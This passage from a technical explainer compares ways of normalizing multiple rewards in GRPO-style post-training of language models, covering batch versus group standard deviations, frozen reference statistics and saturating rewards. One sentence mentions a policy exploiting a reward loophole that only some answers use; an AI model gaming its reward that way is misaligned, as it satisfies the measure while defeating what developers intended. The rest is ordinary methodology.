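The free constants are a reason to subtract each prompt's own mean, but not to divide by each prompt's own standard deviation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, separate the two steps. One version of their algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the results over the whole training batch. They apply it to a single reward. With several, a developer could apply it to each reward rₖ before adding:

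cₖ(x, y) = rₖ(x, y) − mean of rₖ over the group of answers to x

normalized rₖ(x, y) = cₖ(x, y) / (standard deviation of cₖ over the batch).

In the two-person example, person 1's centered scores are 5 and −5 on X, and 0.5 and −0.5 on Y. Both people's centered scores have a standard deviation of 3.55. On X, a leads by 2.81 on person 1's scale and trails by 0.28 on person 2's, so a wins. On Y, b wins by the same margin. Adding 100 to person 1's scores on X doesn't change either result.

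The order of subtracting the mean and computing the standard deviation matters. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also describes a variant that subtracts each prompt's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards in the batch. The paper uses this variant with only one reward, so the common divisor can't shift a trade-off between rewards. With several Bradley-Terry rewards, the arbitrary constants would again affect the weights, and person 1 would lose both prompts.

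The two-step method also limits what a person can gain by exaggerating. Suppose person 1 wants to win Y as well as X, and reports a gap of 10 on both. With a pooled min-max scale, person 1 still wins X and now ties on Y. With the two-step method, both of person 1's gaps become 2, while person 2's are 0.28 and 2.81, so person 1 still loses Y. The normalization fixes the sum of the squares of each person's gaps, so widening one gap narrows the other, and neither person can win both prompts, whatever they report.

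The drawback is that nearly all of a group's influence can be concentrated on a few extreme prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two answers each. One group scores the two answers 1,000 points apart on one prompt and 1 point apart on the rest, while another group scores them 1 point apart on every prompt. After normalization, the first group has only about 1/32 of the second group's influence on each of the other 999 prompts. This is reasonable if the one prompt matters that much to the first group. But very wide Bradley-Terry gaps come mostly from extrapolation, as discussed in the section on ranks, so a developer might cap them before measuring the spread.

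### Tests with a single reward

The experiments on pooled spreads use a single reward or a single total, so they show how the choice affects learning but not how it affects trade-offs between rewards.

Hu and colleagues object to dividing by a group's own standard deviation for three reasons. It biases the estimated advantage, because the same few rewards determine both the numerator and the denominator. It rewards a policy for beating its other answers to the same prompt, which they think encourages overfitting. And when all answers score nearly the same, the divisor approaches zero and the advantages "explode". The third objection is overstated for a single group, since no z-score among eight answers can exceed 2.65. The real problem is that the division magnifies small differences, as noted earlier.

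*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with two groups of three answers. One group scores 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Z-scoring turns both into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In a diagnostic run, training without dividing by the standard deviation improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so if the noise in the rewards stays the same, a prompt with a tenth of the standard deviation has a bound 100 times as high.

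Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two scales directly in *Part I*, a study of training techniques for mathematical reasoning. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on batches of 128 problems, with a group of eight answers to each. When they subtracted the group's mean, dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy than dividing by the group's. They also tested training without any division, this time subtracting the mean of the whole batch. Leaving out the division made training more stable on easy problems, where the rewards soon became nearly identical, but made little difference on hard ones.

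When Hu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematical problems with Python tools, the two-step method averaged 24.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The two-step runs also used a different estimate of the KL penalty, so the normalization may not account for the whole gain. In another test, a model trained with GRPO on only 30 competition problems solved 95.0% of them but none of the next year's problems on the first attempt, while a model trained with Hu and colleagues' algorithm solved 71.0% and 2.5%. That run used a version of the algorithm that takes the mean as well as the scale from the whole batch, which would bring back the problem of free constants with Bradley-Terry rewards.

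*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* defends the per-prompt division because it adapts the size of the update to each prompt. That may speed up learning with one reward. With several rewards, a developer could get the same benefit by putting each reward on a pooled scale, adding them, and dividing the total by its standard deviation in the group. In the two-person example, a would still win X and b would still win Y.

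### Freezing the statistics before training

Pooled statistics can stay fixed or change with the policy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, fix them for a system that answers medical questions. Their rewards include pass-or-fail checks and reward models with unbounded scores. Before reward training, they sample answers from the starting model on a set of validation prompts and compute each reward's mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. They use these numbers throughout training:

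normalized rₖ = (rₖ − μₖ) / σₖ, limited to the range from −5 to 5.

The paper calls this Reference-Frozen Normalization. It argues that the policy changes quickly early in training, so statistics that tracked it would fluctuate and keep changing the objective. With frozen statistics, a weight keeps the same meaning throughout training.

The limit of 5 reduces the penalty for rare failures. In the earlier section on equal variances, failing a check that only 0.1% of reference answers fail lowered the score by about 32 points. With the limit, it lowers the score by about 5. For pass-or-fail checks, the limit takes effect once fewer than 1 in 26 reference answers fail.

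The limit can also affect ordinary scores as the policy improves. If a reward is normally distributed and unrelated to the others, the exact solution with a weight of 0.5 and β = 0.1 would raise its average by 5 reference standard deviations. About half of the answers would then be above the limit, where a better score would not increase the reward, as also happens when scores are capped at a percentile.

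Free constants can also affect μₖ and σₖ here, because both are computed across many prompts. Xu and colleagues train their model of overall correctness on pairs of answers to the same question, so part of its σₖ may reflect arbitrary differences between questions. Subtracting each question's mean before computing σₖ would remove these differences.

Compared with the baseline, the normalized scheme raised the honesty score from 0.77 to 0.83 and the comprehensiveness score from 0.17 to 0.23, while relevance stayed almost the same and answers became 35% longer. Physicians also compared two ways of weighting the normalized rewards on 100 difficult cases. The better weighting won 32 comparisons, lost 15 and tied 53, and it made 9 severe errors while the other made 21. Both weightings used frozen statistics, so these results don't show whether freezing helped.

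The weaker weighting method shows how an adaptive scale can go wrong. It adjusted the weights during training so that every reward's weighted average made up an equal share of the total. As the model learned formatting, the weight on formatting fell and the weights on harder objectives rose. Formatting then got worse, its weight rose again, and the cycle repeated. Xu and colleagues say this happened because the method didn't account for what the model was ready to learn. Another likely cause is that the method equalized averages, which start near zero after z-scoring and so make the shares unstable. GRPO also subtracts the group's average, so a reward's average is a poor measure of its influence on the update.

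### When one reward saturates

Suppose half of the reference answers pass a check, and training gradually raises this share. A second reward is uncorrelated with the check, has the same weight, and keeps its original spread. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the check's standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G when k of G answers pass. The table compares frozen statistics with statistics recomputed from the current policy's answers. Influence is the check's correlation with the total, as in the section on group normalization.

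| Answers that pass | Standard deviation | Cost of failing, frozen | Cost of failing, recomputed | Influence, frozen | Influence, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 2.0 | 10.1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

With frozen statistics, the penalty for each failure stays the same, so the check loses influence as failures become rare. Recomputing the statistics raises the penalty as failures become rare, which keeps the check's influence constant. Suppose the rewards represent two groups and the policy satisfies the first group early. Frozen statistics then shift influence to the second group, while recomputed statistics preserve the first group's full influence even when only small differences in its reward remain.

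The reverse happens when a reward's spread grows, for example because the policy has found a loophole that only some answers use. If the spread doubles, the reward's influence rises from 0.71 to 0.89 with frozen statistics but stays at 0.71 with recomputed ones. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment, both fixed and group statistics prevented the collapse into overly simple Japanese, so either can be enough when the original problem is a large difference in scale.

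Adding raw rewards before normalizing, as GRPO does, also reduces the influence of a saturated reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that such a reward's contribution to the advantage vanishes once its spread is small compared with that of the other rewards. For example, once every answer in a group earns the format reward, that reward adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. This conflicts with *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026), which describes a format reward that saturates early and then dominates the total.

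GDPO, by contrast, keeps a saturated reward at full strength until all answers in the group score exactly the same. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) therefore adds a factor that adjusts each reward's weight for saturation. It also shows that with only one reward, if M of B groups still have varying scores, GDPO's final division by the batch's standard deviation multiplies those groups' advantages by √(B/M). This doubles their updates when only a quarter of the groups vary.

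Some methods smooth the statistics instead of freezing them. A running average depends on how quickly it discounts old scores, and *K-Score* (2026) points out that it doesn't account for the uncertainty of its estimates. The paper uses a Kalman filter, which uses the uncertainty of the current estimate to determine how much each new observation changes it. Smoothing slows changes in the reward weights, but a reward that stays saturated still gains weight eventually.

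*DCPO* (2025) accumulates statistics for each prompt over successive rounds of training. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt fail in the first round and all eight pass in the second. Each round has a standard deviation of zero, but the two together have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Normalizing with the combined statistics gives every second-round answer an advantage of 1, so training still reinforces the improvement. With several rewards, a newly saturated reward still contributes to the total, but its influence fades as more rounds of passing answers enter the average.
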